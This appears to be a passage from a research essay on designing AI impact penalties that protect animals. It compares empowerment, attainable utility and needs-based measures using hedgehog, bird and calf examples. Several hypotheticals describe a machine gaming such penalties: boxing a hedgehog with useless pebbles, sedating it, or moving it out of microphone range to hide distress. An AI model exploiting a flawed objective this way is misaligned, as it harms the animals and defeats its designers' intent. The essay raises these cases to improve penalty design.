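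Choice tests can show more directly whether a hedgehog that freezes near a mower would rather avoid it. Researchers could connect two similar pens and run a bladeless mower in one of them at the same time each night, switching which pen has the mower from one animal to the next. Once a hedgehog had learned the routine, they could record which pen it went to before the mower started. A freezing reflex would then be much less likely to determine the result. Demand experiments also make the animal work for its choice.

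Researchers should test animals that have lived in confinement only after the animals have had time to get used to the new option. Even then, early life may have left an animal permanently afraid of open spaces, and the researchers would have to decide whether to respect that fear or help the animal overcome it. A choice test would not reveal an ecological trap. Hatchlings given a choice between the sea and a lamp would probably choose the lamp again, so researchers would also need to know which choice the animals survive.

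### Ziesche's proposal

*AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (Ziesche, 2021) proposes using AI to find out what animals value. Ziesche calls this *value extraction* and treats it separately from combining the values of different individuals. AI systems would take in many kinds of raw data about animals, including camera and satellite footage, movements recorded by implanted tags, and body measurements such as temperature. They would then look for patterns related to the animals' wellbeing, using methods such as inverse reinforcement learning.

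Ziesche wants the systems to have the raw data, not just people's conclusions from it, because many people eat animals or use their habitats and so have a stake in the answer. This worry is reasonable, especially since the choice of planner gives a biased observer so much freedom in interpreting behaviour. A farmer could describe a hen's attempts to leave its cage as a pointless reflex, and no one could refute this from the hen's behaviour alone.

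But raw data doesn't remove the need for assumptions. AI systems may well discover patterns that people have missed, as Ziesche hopes, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to an observer that knows an animal's policy perfectly, so greater intelligence doesn't remove the need either. If people don't supply the assumptions about the animal's mistakes, the AI system has to get them from somewhere else, and they may then be harder to examine.

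Ziesche also distinguishes an animal's *revealed preferences*, what its behaviour suggests it wants, from its *interests*, what is good for it. The hatchlings' revealed preference is to reach the lamp, but it is in their interest to reach the sea. Ziesche associates preferences with behavioural evidence and interests with physiological evidence. Ideally, the physiological evidence would be measurements of the brain processes behind wellbeing, but science can't yet provide these.

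Body measurements could still help with some of the misreadings. If a hedgehog's stress hormones rise sharply while it stands in front of a mower, it is unlikely to be there because it likes the mower. But collecting such data can involve capturing and tagging wild animals, which Ziesche notes can be stressful for them, and a newly tagged hedgehog may not behave as it normally would.

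## Where empowerment and goal attainment disagree, and what each must know about the animal

A designer who penalizes lost empowerment doesn't need to find out what an animal's goals are. This would be a great advantage if an animal's empowerment always fell when its goals became harder to reach. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how closely empowerment and goal attainment are connected. They studied a person helped by a robot, but some of their results also apply to a hedgehog and a mower.

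### A measure of goal attainment

The comparison requires a score for goal attainment in bits, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, had proposed one. In this *capability measure*, a candidate goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all those in which the hedgehog is at the water bowl. $C_g(s)$ is the hedgehog's chance of getting there from state $s$ if it tries, with a discount for delay. It equals 1 if the hedgehog is already there. Otherwise, as long as time remains, it is

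$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, given what the mower does and how the hedgehog behaves when it pursues $g$. The measure then combines all the candidate goals:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the hedgehog can always reach whichever of four feeding places it wants, and delay doesn't matter, it scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If an erratic mower gives each attempt a one-half chance of failing, and the exponent $\zeta$ is 2, each place contributes $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. The four contributions sum to 1, so the hedgehog scores $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

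Heitzig and Potham derive from a set of axioms that the exponent must be above 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They suggest 2 for its symmetry. An individual that can pick any of $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$. With an exponent of 2, an individual that gets a random one of them, whatever it does, scores $-\log_2 k$.

The measure allows for imperfect planning. An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, treats a person as acting partly from habit and partly on imperfect plans.

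Imperfect planning can make extra options harmful. Suppose an individual with $k$ options picks the one it wants with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means better planning. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the capability measure peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, while empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits over the same range. To apply this to hedgehogs, a designer would need a value of $\beta$ for them.

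### The chain of bounds

Suppose an observer follows the hedgehog's path $\xi$ and tries to work out which of $N$ goals it was pursuing. *Goal revelation* is how much the path tells the observer, in bits. If $G$ is the goal, this is the mutual information $I(G;\xi \mid s)$. *Realised influence*, written $I(A \to \xi \mid s)$, is the information that the hedgehog's actual actions carry into its path. It is a relative of effective empowerment, calculated across all the goals the animal might have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

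$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; E(s)$$

Here $E(s)$ is empowerment in the version that counts whole paths and lets the individual react as it goes. $B(s)$ is a floor that depends on goal attainment. It is zero when $W(s)$ is zero or less, and otherwise

$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{W(s)}}{N}$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$.

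The first inequality holds because the observer can guess the goal by seeing which one the hedgehog reaches. If the hedgehog usually reaches its goal, the guess is usually right, and it is wrong at a rate of at most $e$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that rate into a minimum number of bits. The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the hedgehog's actions. The third holds for the same reason that effective empowerment never exceeds empowerment.

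If the four feeding places are all within five steps and the hedgehog goes straight to whichever it wants, the first three quantities are all 2 bits. Its empowerment over whole paths is still 11.6 bits, but it never needs most of that influence.

The chain makes low empowerment a reliable warning of poor goal attainment. If a hedgehog has no empowerment at all, its average chance of attaining four separate goals can't exceed one in four. High empowerment doesn't guarantee a high average chance, as the next example shows.

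### A board of useless switches

A person stands in a hallway with four doors and a board of seven switches, and has three steps in which to act. The person's only possible goals are to enter one of the four rooms. A robot chooses whether the doors or the switches work.

If the switches work, the person can flip any of the seven or wait at each of the three steps, so there are $8^3 = 512$ paths. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any step or stay in the hallway, so there are 13 paths.

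| Robot's setting | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Doors work | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore turn on the switches and lock every door. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

An impact penalty that counts only losses does no better here. If the doors work in the baseline and the robot makes the switches work instead, empowerment rises, so the robot incurs no penalty for making every goal unattainable. If the switches work in the baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of 5.30 bits for making the doors work.

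Random goals fail in the same way. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (TurnTrout, 2018) conjectures that the content of the auxiliary goals may hardly matter for advanced agents, because power helps achieve almost any goal. In the hallway, the content determines whether the measure favours the switches or the doors. Suppose each goal gives a random score between 0 and 1 to every combination of room and switch positions. With working switches, the person can end up in any of 64 states, and the best of 64 random scores averages 0.985. With working doors, the person can end up in only five states, and the best score averages 0.833. Random goals therefore favour the switches too, whereas a goal list made up of the four rooms favours the doors.

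### An interface that delivers the wrong outcome

Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a 0.9 probability of attaining whichever one they pursue. Otherwise, the path ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is then 0.9 bits, and the floor with an exponent of 1 is 0.53 bits.

Now someone rewires the interface so that pursuing the first goal produces the second outcome, and pursuing the second goal produces the first. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still tell which goal the person was pursuing, so revelation remains 0.9 bits. But the person never attains either goal, so the floor falls to zero.

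Suppose a hedgehog has two flaps, one leading to its nest and the other to its feeding ground. If a machine swaps where they lead, the hedgehog can still choose between two distinguishable results, so its empowerment is still 1 bit. The capability measure detects the harm for as long as the hedgehog keeps pushing the flap it is used to. If it learns the new arrangement after a night or two, the harm is temporary.

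Attainable utility calculated for a perfect planner that knows about the swap would show no loss even on the first night. As with the turtle hatchlings and the lamp, goal attainment improves on empowerment here only if the designer has modelled how the animal actually behaves.

### How often the measures disagree

Both examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, an individual had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the goal, and the individual always took the action most likely to produce it.

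| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same state ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and the attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the attainment floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

Two random rankings of the states would agree on the best one 2% of the time, so the two measures are substantially related. Even when they disagree on the best state, they are often close. The state with the highest revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

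An impact penalty, however, compares the state the agent has produced with the baseline rather than looking for the best state. The correlations in the table are Kendall's, which count how many pairs of states two measures put in the same order. A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and goal attainment agree on about 79% of pairs. For the other 21%, a change between the two states is a loss by one measure and a gain by the other.

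Real gardens will probably produce more disagreement than the simulation, where every outcome was a goal and nobody had rewired anything, so neither of the two failures could occur. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### From people to animals

The chain of bounds holds for a hedgehog if it pursues one goal at a time from a known list, no path satisfies two of the goals, and the designer's model of how it pursues each goal is accurate. A hedgehog that drinks on its way home breaks the second condition. The proof also assumes that the hedgehog, the mower and the observer can all see the complete state of the world, which no hedgehog can.

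Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a second floor for goals that overlap. It needs only $\bar P$, how often individuals attain the goal they are pursuing, and $\bar K$, how many goals an average path satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

If hedgehogs with five possible goals attain the one they want on 80% of nights, and an average night's path satisfies 1.5 of the five, their empowerment is at least 0.77 bits. The proposal is to monitor an AI system by calculating this lower bound from records of its use, but the records must include what each individual was trying to do. People can report their goals, whereas someone would have to infer a hedgehog's goal from the same tracks that show its path.

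The failures carry over to animals more easily than the guarantee does. The switch-board problem requires only that an animal can make and perceive changes that are of no use to it. Suppose a machine shuts the hedgehog in a box too small to walk around in, with seven pebbles in reach. At each step the hedgehog can push one pebble to a second position or back again, or do nothing. After five steps there are 120 possible arrangements, so a hedgehog that perceives them has 6.91 bits of empowerment, compared with 5.93 on the open lawn. The machine therefore incurs no penalty, although the hedgehog can no longer reach water, food, its nest or a mate. Counting whole paths widens the gap, to 15 bits in the box and 11.6 on the lawn.

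Loose material is sometimes useful to an animal. A hedgehog has little use for dead leaves in June but needs them for its nest in autumn, and hens will work to get straw. Deciding which kind of influence is useless therefore requires the knowledge of the species that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When the goal list is wrong

Goal attainment can only be as good a measure as its list of goals. If the list leaves out reaching the next garden, the measure doesn't penalize closing the gap in the fence that leads there, though closing it would lower empowerment if the gap is within the horizon. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer can misspecify or manipulate the list, for example by splitting some goals into more variations than others.

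They suggest that a designer could avoid choosing goals by making every possible state a goal. But then every arrangement of the pebbles counts as a goal, and the box again scores higher than the lawn. Heitzig and Potham prove that with one goal for each outcome, an exponent of 1 and perfect planning, the capability measure is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice. The two are equal when each action has only one possible result.

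Empowerment is therefore close to goal attainment with a very long list of goals, which the sensor model determines. A designer who removes the pebbles from the hedgehog's sensor model because they don't matter to hedgehogs is implicitly using knowledge of hedgehog welfare.

The capability measure also has a flaw when the goals are needs. It was designed for people who might want any of many things, and it favours doing one thing reliably over doing two things unreliably. With an exponent of 2, a hedgehog with an even chance of finding food and an even chance of finding water scores −1 bit. A hedgehog that is certain to find food but can't find water scores higher, at 0 bits, even though it will die of thirst. The needs-based penalty avoids this because it compares each need with the baseline separately.

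### What the designer has to know

The table compares how much the designer must know about the animal to use each measure. Attainable utility appears three times because what else the designer must find out depends on where the goals come from.

| Measure | World dynamics | Actions | Senses | Planning ability | Behavioural data | Welfare knowledge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
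| Empowerment | Results of every action sequence, including those never tried | Full list | Decide which results count | Assumed perfect | Only to check the model | None openly, but some in the sensor model | Counts influence the animal has no use for |
| Effective empowerment | Can come from recordings | Must be visible in recordings | Decide which results count | Already in the behaviour | A great deal | None openly | Gives predictable animals a score near zero |
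| Attainable utility, random goals | How to reach arbitrary states | Full list | Affect what the animal can find | Needed for goals no animal has | Of little help | None | Buries needs among irrelevant goals |
| Attainable utility, needs-based goals | How to meet each need | Those relevant to the needs | Affect what the animal can find | Needed for each need | Some, to estimate success | A great deal | Ignores needs missing from the list |
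| Attainable utility, inferred goals | Needed to infer goals and to predict success | Those in the recordings, plus alternatives | Affect how to interpret behaviour | Needed to infer goals and to predict success | A great deal | Enough to rule out misreadings | Mistakes habits and errors for wishes |

The column on senses shows an advantage of attainable utility, which is that the designer can include a danger the animal can't perceive. For the bumblebees that couldn't taste pesticides, a measure based on a goal such as being alive tomorrow would register the loss at once.

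Assuming perfect planning can overstate an animal's options. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* points out that some policy would have the reader choose the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say the reader has the power to win. Likewise, an animal may be better off with three places it can find than with five if it has practically no chance of finding two of them. Attainable utility can account for this if the designer uses a realistic policy, but standard empowerment can't.

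Empowerment is hard to compute, so *AvE* (2020), which trains assistants to help people, calculates it directly only in simple environments. In other environments, it uses a substitute based on how widely random behaviour spreads out. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested that substitute in a grid where an assistant could move obstacles out of a simulated person's way. With more than a few obstacles, the assistant using the substitute did worse than one acting at random.

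The same paper proves that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward a person achieves over a long horizon. But the proof assumes that the person's goals are spread evenly over all states, much like random goals, and that the person can eventually reach every state. Neither assumption holds for a hedgehog that has only a few needs and lives behind a fence it can't cross.

The treatment of predictable behaviour is also worse for animals than for people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing assistant to complete predictable text, because writing it would give the person little influence over what follows. That is sensible for routine text, but a hedgehog's walk home at dawn is just as predictable and the hedgehog has to make it itself.

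### Choosing a measure

For a hedgehog, a farmed mink or a dairy cow, needs-based attainable utility seems the best main measure. Welfare scientists know enough about these animals to write a useful list of their needs, and weighting those needs somewhat wrongly does less damage than treating pebbles and water alike, as empowerment does. Where researchers have good tracking data on individuals, goals inferred from the data can add detail to the list but shouldn't replace it.

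Empowerment is more useful as a second check, especially against confinement. The chain of bounds supports penalizing an agent heavily for bringing an animal's empowerment close to zero and giving less weight to changes at higher levels. The designer should restrict the sensor model for this check to the animal's own position, so that the hedgehog in the box has 0 bits of empowerment however many pebbles it has. This check would miss the removal of nesting material, which the needs list should cover.

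For a little-known species, the designer may have no useful list of goals. Empowerment is then the natural starting point, since an animal's body and movements give at least some idea of where it can go. But researchers who don't know what an animal needs often don't know what it senses either, which reduces empowerment's advantage.

Effective empowerment is better suited to monitoring than to penalties. If recordings show that hedgehogs use less of a garden after a mower arrives, someone should find out whether fear is the cause. Random goals are the weakest measure when used alone. Like empowerment, they count influence that is useless to the animal, and they also require the designer to predict how an animal would pursue goals it never has.

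A designer can also calculate both empowerment and needs-based attainment in simulation and examine where they disagree. If closing a gap in the fence sharply lowers a hedgehog's empowerment but affects none of its listed needs, the list may be missing something, or the hedgehog may have no use for the next garden. A choice test could help decide which explanation is right before anyone lets the mower control the gap.

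## Harms to animals that leave their options intact

Suppose the mower passes the hedgehog's nest every night without touching the nest or the animal, and blocks the way for only a few seconds. The hedgehog can reach the same water, food and cover as before, but it may spend part of every night afraid. The penalty for this could be zero, even with a sensible action set, horizon and list of needs.

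### The objection

Two situations can offer an animal exactly the same outcomes and still feel very different. Let $a$ be any sequence of actions and $o$ any outcome, and suppose that for two states $s$ and $s'$

$$p(o \mid a, s) = p(o \mid a, s') \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } o$$

The hedgehog can then bring about the same outcomes with the same probabilities from either state. Empowerment depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same in both. Attainable utility is also the same if the goals depend only on the outcomes. If the hedgehog suffers in $s$ but not in $s'$, neither measure reflects the difference. This is the reverse of the yoked experiments, which kept the shocks equal and varied the animals' control.

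Adding pain to the hedgehog's sensor model doesn't solve this for empowerment. If the hedgehog is in pain whatever it does, it can still produce 61 distinguishable results in five steps on the open lawn. If it can reach every square either with or without pain, it can produce 122, and its empowerment rises by 1 bit. A machine could therefore raise the hedgehog's empowerment by fitting it with a painful device and a working off switch.

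Death and maiming do remove outcomes an animal could otherwise reach, so the measures count these harms, though possibly with the wrong weight. But the measures can still miss the pain of dying. A hedgehog that dies slowly from an infected wound keeps some of its options for longer than one that dies at once, so a penalty on lost options would, if anything, be smaller for the slow death.

### Harms the measures can miss

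Pain is the simplest case. A small burn or puncture may hurt for days without stopping an animal from walking, feeding or getting home.

Fear and noise can also harm an animal without reducing its options. Berger, Barthel and colleagues, who studied hedgehogs in Berlin, describe an open-air music festival as a major stressor for them. But some noise does reduce an animal's options by drowning out sounds it needs to hear. *Noisy anthropogenic infrastructure interferes with alarm responses in Savannah sparrows* concerns birds that nest on the ground, where a parent that brings food while a predator is near can reveal the nest. If noise hides an alarm call, the parent loses the chance to wait, and a measure of its options could register that loss if it accounts for the parent's ability to react to what it hears.

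The loss of a companion is also a mixed case. Nogues, Ede and colleagues (2023), in *Can a social partner alleviate conditioned place aversion*, studied social buffering in calves, where a companion's presence reduces an animal's response to stress. If the sensor model includes the companion, removing the companion means the calf loses the outcome of being next to it. If the model includes only the calf's own position, the removal increases the calf's empowerment. For example, a companion standing still in a pen of 13 squares takes up one of them, so removing it adds 0.12 bits.

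Boredom is harder to detect because repetition doesn't reduce an animal's empowerment. An animal that has done everything its pen allows a hundred times can still do all of it.

A machine can also change what an animal wants. A mild sedative might leave a hedgehog able to cross the lawn but not wanting to. A mower that blew air at the hedgehog whenever it approached a gap in the fence could train it to avoid the gap, even though the gap stayed open. Whether such a change harms the animal depends on what it stops wanting, since training a hedgehog to avoid a busy road would probably help it.

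A penalty that compares each animal with its own baseline also can't count harms that come from breeding. Suppose a breeder produces hens that have no wish to bathe in dust, and then keeps them on bare floors. No hen has lost anything, because these hens would never have existed without the breeder's work, so there is no baseline in which they are better off. For the same reason, the penalty can't count lameness that a bird owes to its breeding. Chickens reared for meat, called broilers, reach slaughter weight in about 40 days, and *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* notes that studies have repeatedly linked rapid weight gain to lameness.

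### The sound of predators

Zanette, White and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, tested whether fear of predators can harm birds whose nests no predator can reach. They studied wild song sparrows on small islands off British Columbia, where predators normally take at least half of the young. They protected every nest with electric fencing and netting, and continuous video confirmed that predators took no eggs or chicks.

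Throughout the 130-day breeding season, 12 females heard recordings of predators such as raccoons, hawks and owls. Another 12 heard recordings of harmless animals such as geese, seals and hummingbirds. The researchers matched each predator sound with a similar harmless one, such as a raven's caw with a goose's honk. Speakers played the sounds every few minutes, day and night, for four days at a time, with four-day breaks in between.

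The females that heard predators produced 40% fewer offspring over the season (p < 0.001). They laid fewer eggs, a smaller share of the eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died. They built their nests in denser, thornier vegetation, fled from people at a greater distance, and sat on their eggs for shorter stretches. They and their mates fed the nestlings less often, and the broods weighed less.

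The recordings took away no food or nest sites, so a measure of the places and food within the birds' reach would have been the same for both groups. But the frightened birds had fewer young, so the two groups' options were not entirely equal. The experiment measured only behaviour and offspring, so we have to infer that the birds were afraid.

Researchers could test the effect of the mower's noise in a similar way. They could play recordings of a mower near some hedgehog nests and equally loud but familiar sounds near others, then compare how well the young grow.

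### Calves in two matching pens

An experiment on calves comes closer to holding options equal. Farmers burn off calves' horn buds with a hot iron, a procedure called disbudding, and the burns hurt once the local anaesthetic wears off. For *Assessing the affective component of pain, and the efficacy of pain control* (2019), Ede, von Keyserlingk and Weary disbudded 31 calves one bud at a time, two days apart. Each calf had a local anaesthetic both times but a longer-acting painkiller only once. It spent the six hours after each procedure in one of two compartments of the same size, with different coloured shapes on the walls. Some days later, the researchers let each calf roam between the compartments.

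The 16 calves given meloxicam as their painkiller spent more time in the compartment where they had received it (p = 0.01) and lay down there more often. A calf could do much the same things in either compartment, so a difference in options can hardly explain the preference.

The other 15 calves received ketoprofen and avoided the compartment where they had received it (p < 0.001). Ede and colleagues suggest that the drug wore off during the six hours, so the pain was getting worse towards the end. People also tend to judge a painful experience by its final moments rather than by how long it lasted. If that is the explanation, the calves avoided the place where they had suffered less pain overall. A designer who inferred their goals from this choice would conclude that giving them ketoprofen harmed them.

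### Testing the four measures

The table shows how a penalty based on each measure would treat these cases. Empowerment here is assumed to count only the animal's own position, and the needs list to contain only places and resources unless otherwise noted.

| Harm | Empowerment | Random goals | Needs-based goals | Inferred goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mower frightens hedgehog in its nest | No loss | Almost no loss | No loss unless calm is listed | Loss only if its behaviour shows that it wants to avoid the mower |
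| Pain that doesn't limit movement | No loss | Almost no loss | No loss unless comfort is listed | Loss if it has a way to seek relief |
| Companion removed | Slight gain | Almost no loss | Loss if company is listed | Loss if it used to seek company |
| Boredom | No loss | Almost no loss | Loss if novelty is listed | Loss if it used to explore |
| Training to avoid an open gap | No loss | No loss for a perfect planner | Loss if it can no longer meet a need | No loss once the estimate reflects the training |

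A penalty based on an animal's inferred goals covers the most harms, but those goals are also the easiest measure to misread. As with the closed gap in the fence, a program that keeps updating its estimate of the hedgehog's goals would stop penalizing the mower once the hedgehog had moved to another nest.

An animal can reveal pain through its choices only if it has something useful to choose. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, offered birds two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that were not lame, and its share of their diet rose with the severity of their lameness. This suggests the lame birds were treating their own pain. However, *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* cautions that food intake varied between birds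 and that a bird's lameness could change in severity during the study.

The same kind of test can miss pain. *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (2008) reports that young hens with trimmed beaks ate no more of the drugged feed than hens with intact beaks. The paper attributes this to the drug not working on pain from severed nerves, in which case the birds would have had no reason to choose it. In *Evaluating conditioned place preference in calves*, Adcock and Tucker (2026) trained 44 calves to associate one visual pattern with a local anaesthetic and another with salt water. Even calves disbudded six hours earlier showed no preference between the patterns, although other evidence shows that calves are in pain at that stage.

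Preferences can also be misleading when they do appear. In *Calves disbudded with local nerve block and analgesic show conditioned place aversion*, Ledger, Ede and colleagues (2026) burned off calves' horn buds, using both an anaesthetic and the painkiller meloxicam. In one of their two experiments, some calves preferred the compartment where they had been disbudded. These calves had spent time in the other compartment two days later, when the painkiller had probably worn off, and may have remembered that day as worse. The result comes from only eight calves, and two other measures of preference didn't confirm it. But an observer who didn't know about the second visit would infer that calves like being disbudded.

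### Pain and fear change behaviour

Defenders of option-based measures can reply that pain and fear usually affect what an animal does, so its *effective* options fall even if its theoretical ones don't. For example, *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999) reports that sound birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds and lame birds in about 34, but lame birds given carprofen took only 18. Over a 20-second horizon, a typical lame bird could reach the end of the course with the drug but not without it. Carprofen also reduces inflammation, so some of the improvement may have come from joints that moved more easily rather than from less pain.

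Fear can keep an animal from using an open door. Rasmussen and colleagues placed 50 hedgehogs, each in its own nest box, in an arena with a toy that flashed and played music. After the box was opened, 27 stayed inside for the full 15 minutes. The study had no comparison group without the toy, so these hedgehogs may have been reacting to the journey or the strange arena. But if the mower keeps a hedgehog in its nest in the same way, a measure based on the animal's actual behaviour will show a loss.

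The sparrow example also supports this reply. Suppose raising young is one of five equally weighted needs, and the designer scores it by the expected number of offspring. If the model accurately describes how frightened birds behave, a 40% drop in offspring lowers the total score by 8%. If the goal is only to raise at least one chick, the loss could be close to zero, because even the frightened birds averaged more than three chicks.

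However, changes in behaviour are an unreliable guide to how bad an animal feels. *Pain and pessimism affect calves play behaviours post disbudding* reports that calves play-fought less after disbudding, and still did a week later, but ran and jumped in play as much as before on the day of the procedure and more the next day. Calves play-fight by pushing with their heads, which were presumably sore. A measure that tracked only their movement around the pen would have shown no loss, or even a gain.

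An animal in great need may also carry on despite its fear. Fear of the mower might make a well-fed hedgehog visit only two of its four feeding places, which could lower its effective empowerment by 1 bit. A starving hedgehog that is just as frightened may still visit all four, and the penalty is then zero.

### Making comfort a goal

Another reply is to list "being free of pain" or "being calm" among the auxiliary goals. The equal-options condition then no longer holds, because the outcomes themselves include how the animal feels. Since the hedgehog may be able to reach a calm state and still spend hours in fear beforehand, it is better to score every moment than to ask whether the hedgehog can eventually become calm. If $f(s)$ is the hedgehog's fear on a scale from 0 to 1, the goal could be

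$$g(s) = 1 - f(s)$$

Measuring the loss of calm requires a model of how fear rises and fades. Suppose the hedgehog's fear jumps from 0 to 1 when the mower passes at the start of an eight-hour night, and the hedgehog can do nothing to shorten it. If the fear halves every ten minutes, the hedgehog loses about 3% of the night's possible calm. If it halves every hour, the loss is 18%. The result depends on the recovery rate, which someone would have to measure in hedgehogs.

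Computational models of animal welfare might eventually supply such numbers. *Computational animal welfare* (Budaev, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated animals with internal states such as hunger and fear. Signals from the gut and the sight of food produce hunger, and signs of a predator produce fear. These motivations compete, and the strongest takes over the animal's attention and behaviour. The strength of this dominant motivation, called arousal, is one of the main indicators of how severe the stress is. The animal then imagines the results of its possible actions and chooses the one it expects to feel best.

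A designer could run a simulated hedgehog of this kind through the same night with and without the mower and compare its fear. The model would also help with the behavioural reply, because it predicts when behaviour should change. Budaev and colleagues expect strong arousal to narrow an animal's behaviour, but expect behaviour to vary more when the animal is uncertain and its needs are mild. If so, slight unease could raise a hedgehog's effective empowerment, and only serious fear would lower it.

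Budaev and colleagues say their proposal is at an early stage. Nobody can observe the model's parameters directly, so they suggest finding them by letting simulated populations evolve in surroundings like those in which the species evolved. They also cite Moore's theorem that observing a simple machine from outside is not enough to identify its inner workings uniquely. Two models could therefore predict a hedgehog's movements equally well but attribute different amounts of fear to it.

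Including feelings in the model also makes it less clear why the animal's options should be measured. If the hedgehog's only goal is to feel well, and the designer uses a realistic model of its behaviour, its attainable utility is a forecast of how it will feel. That forecast may be worth calculating, but it requires the knowledge of the animal's inner life that counting options was meant to make unnecessary.

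### Penalizing signs of distress

A designer could instead leave the option measure as it is and add a second penalty based on signs of distress, such as stress hormones, heart rate or calls:

$$d_{\text{total}} = d_{\text{options}} + \mu \max\big(D(s_t) - D(s'_t),\; 0\big)$$

Here $D$ is a distress score computed from those signs, and $\mu$ sets its weight. Comparing $D$ with the baseline avoids penalizing the mower when a badger frightens the hedgehog.

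The signs of distress are imperfect. Ede and colleagues argue that cortisol and heart rate are weak evidence of how unpleasant pain is to an animal, and think that what an animal learns to avoid is better evidence. Exercise can raise cortisol and heart rate, so a hedgehog chasing beetles might seem distressed by those measures. A frightened hedgehog that freezes may make no sound, and a noisy mower could drown out the calls of one that cries out.

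An agent could also suppress the signs of distress without relieving it. A garden machine might sedate the hedgehog or drive it out of range of the microphone. Designers could reduce this risk by having people check the animals independently and by forbidding the machine to drug or move them.

Adding this penalty means giving up the claim that measuring options is enough. That seems acceptable, since the option measures already needed a separate term for death. For the mower that passes the nest, even a rough distress score would probably be more useful than a better count of reachable squares.

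### What welfare consists of

Browning and Veit explain that welfare scientists usually divide welfare into three overlapping parts: feeling well, functioning well and living a natural life. The strength of the equal-options objection depends on how much each part counts.

Browning and Veit adopt the view that welfare consists only of feelings. If that view is right, the objection is decisive against a penalty that measures only options, because feelings can differ greatly even when options hardly differ, as with the calves.

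If welfare means functioning well, the objection applies to fewer cases. By that standard, the frightened sparrows were clearly worse off because they raised fewer young, but a calf that ate, grew and healed normally after disbudding would not be worse off, however much pain it felt. A list of needs that included health and breeding could then cover most of what matters, as long as the designer modelled the animal's real behaviour.

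If an animal's welfare consists in living naturally, pain is not in itself a harm, since a natural life includes painful things such as hunger and disease. The option measures would still be incomplete, because a hedgehog kept awake by a machine is living less naturally than one kept awake by a fox, even if both can reach the same places.

Some philosophers hold instead that welfare consists in getting what one wants. An animal in pain presumably wants the pain to stop, so on this view attainable utility can represent the harm, provided that wish is on the list of goals. The view has more difficulty when a machine changes what the animal wants. If a hedgehog loses all interest in the next garden, it has no unfulfilled wish to go there, and a defender of this view would have to explain why its earlier wishes should still count.

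Those who value freedom for its own sake sometimes appeal to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Browning and Veit doubt that this reasoning applies to animals. If it does, measures of feeling also miss some harms. For example, if a drug kept a hedgehog permanently content in a pen of 13 squares, a measure of its feelings would show no harm, but its empowerment would still be 2.23 bits lower than on the open lawn.

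## Combining the options of predators, prey, competitors and populations

The mower example has so far included only one hedgehog. A real garden also has beetles, toads, birds and perhaps a fox, and an impact penalty has to combine every animal's loss of options into a single number.

### Comparing bits between species

Suppose a beetle crosses one square in the time a hedgehog crosses five. The beetle can then reach five squares, including its own, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, compared with 5.93 for the hedgehog. If the penalty is the sum of lost bits, killing three beetles adds 6.97 to the penalty and killing the hedgehog adds 5.93, so a mower that had to do one or the other would run over the hedgehog.

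Even this ranking depends on how finely the designer divides the lawn. If the squares are half a metre wide and the beetle can choose between positions a centimetre apart, its five squares contain 12,500 distinguishable results, or 13.6 bits, which is more than the total for two hedgehogs. Bits measure how many results an animal's body and senses let it choose between, which is a poor guide to how much its life matters. Comparing the same hedgehog in two situations at least keeps the body and senses constant.

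One remedy is to divide each loss by the animal's own baseline empowerment, so that death is a 100% loss for every animal. This assumes that all of a beetle's options together matter as much as all of a hedgehog's, so killing three beetles becomes three times as bad as killing the hedgehog. A mower parked on the next square also counts as a 14% loss for the beetle but only a 1% loss for the hedgehog.

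Measuring how well each animal can meet its own needs works better for the parked mower, since a blocked square rarely matters to either animal. But death is still a 100% loss for both, so this measure gives a beetle's needs the same weight as a hedgehog's.

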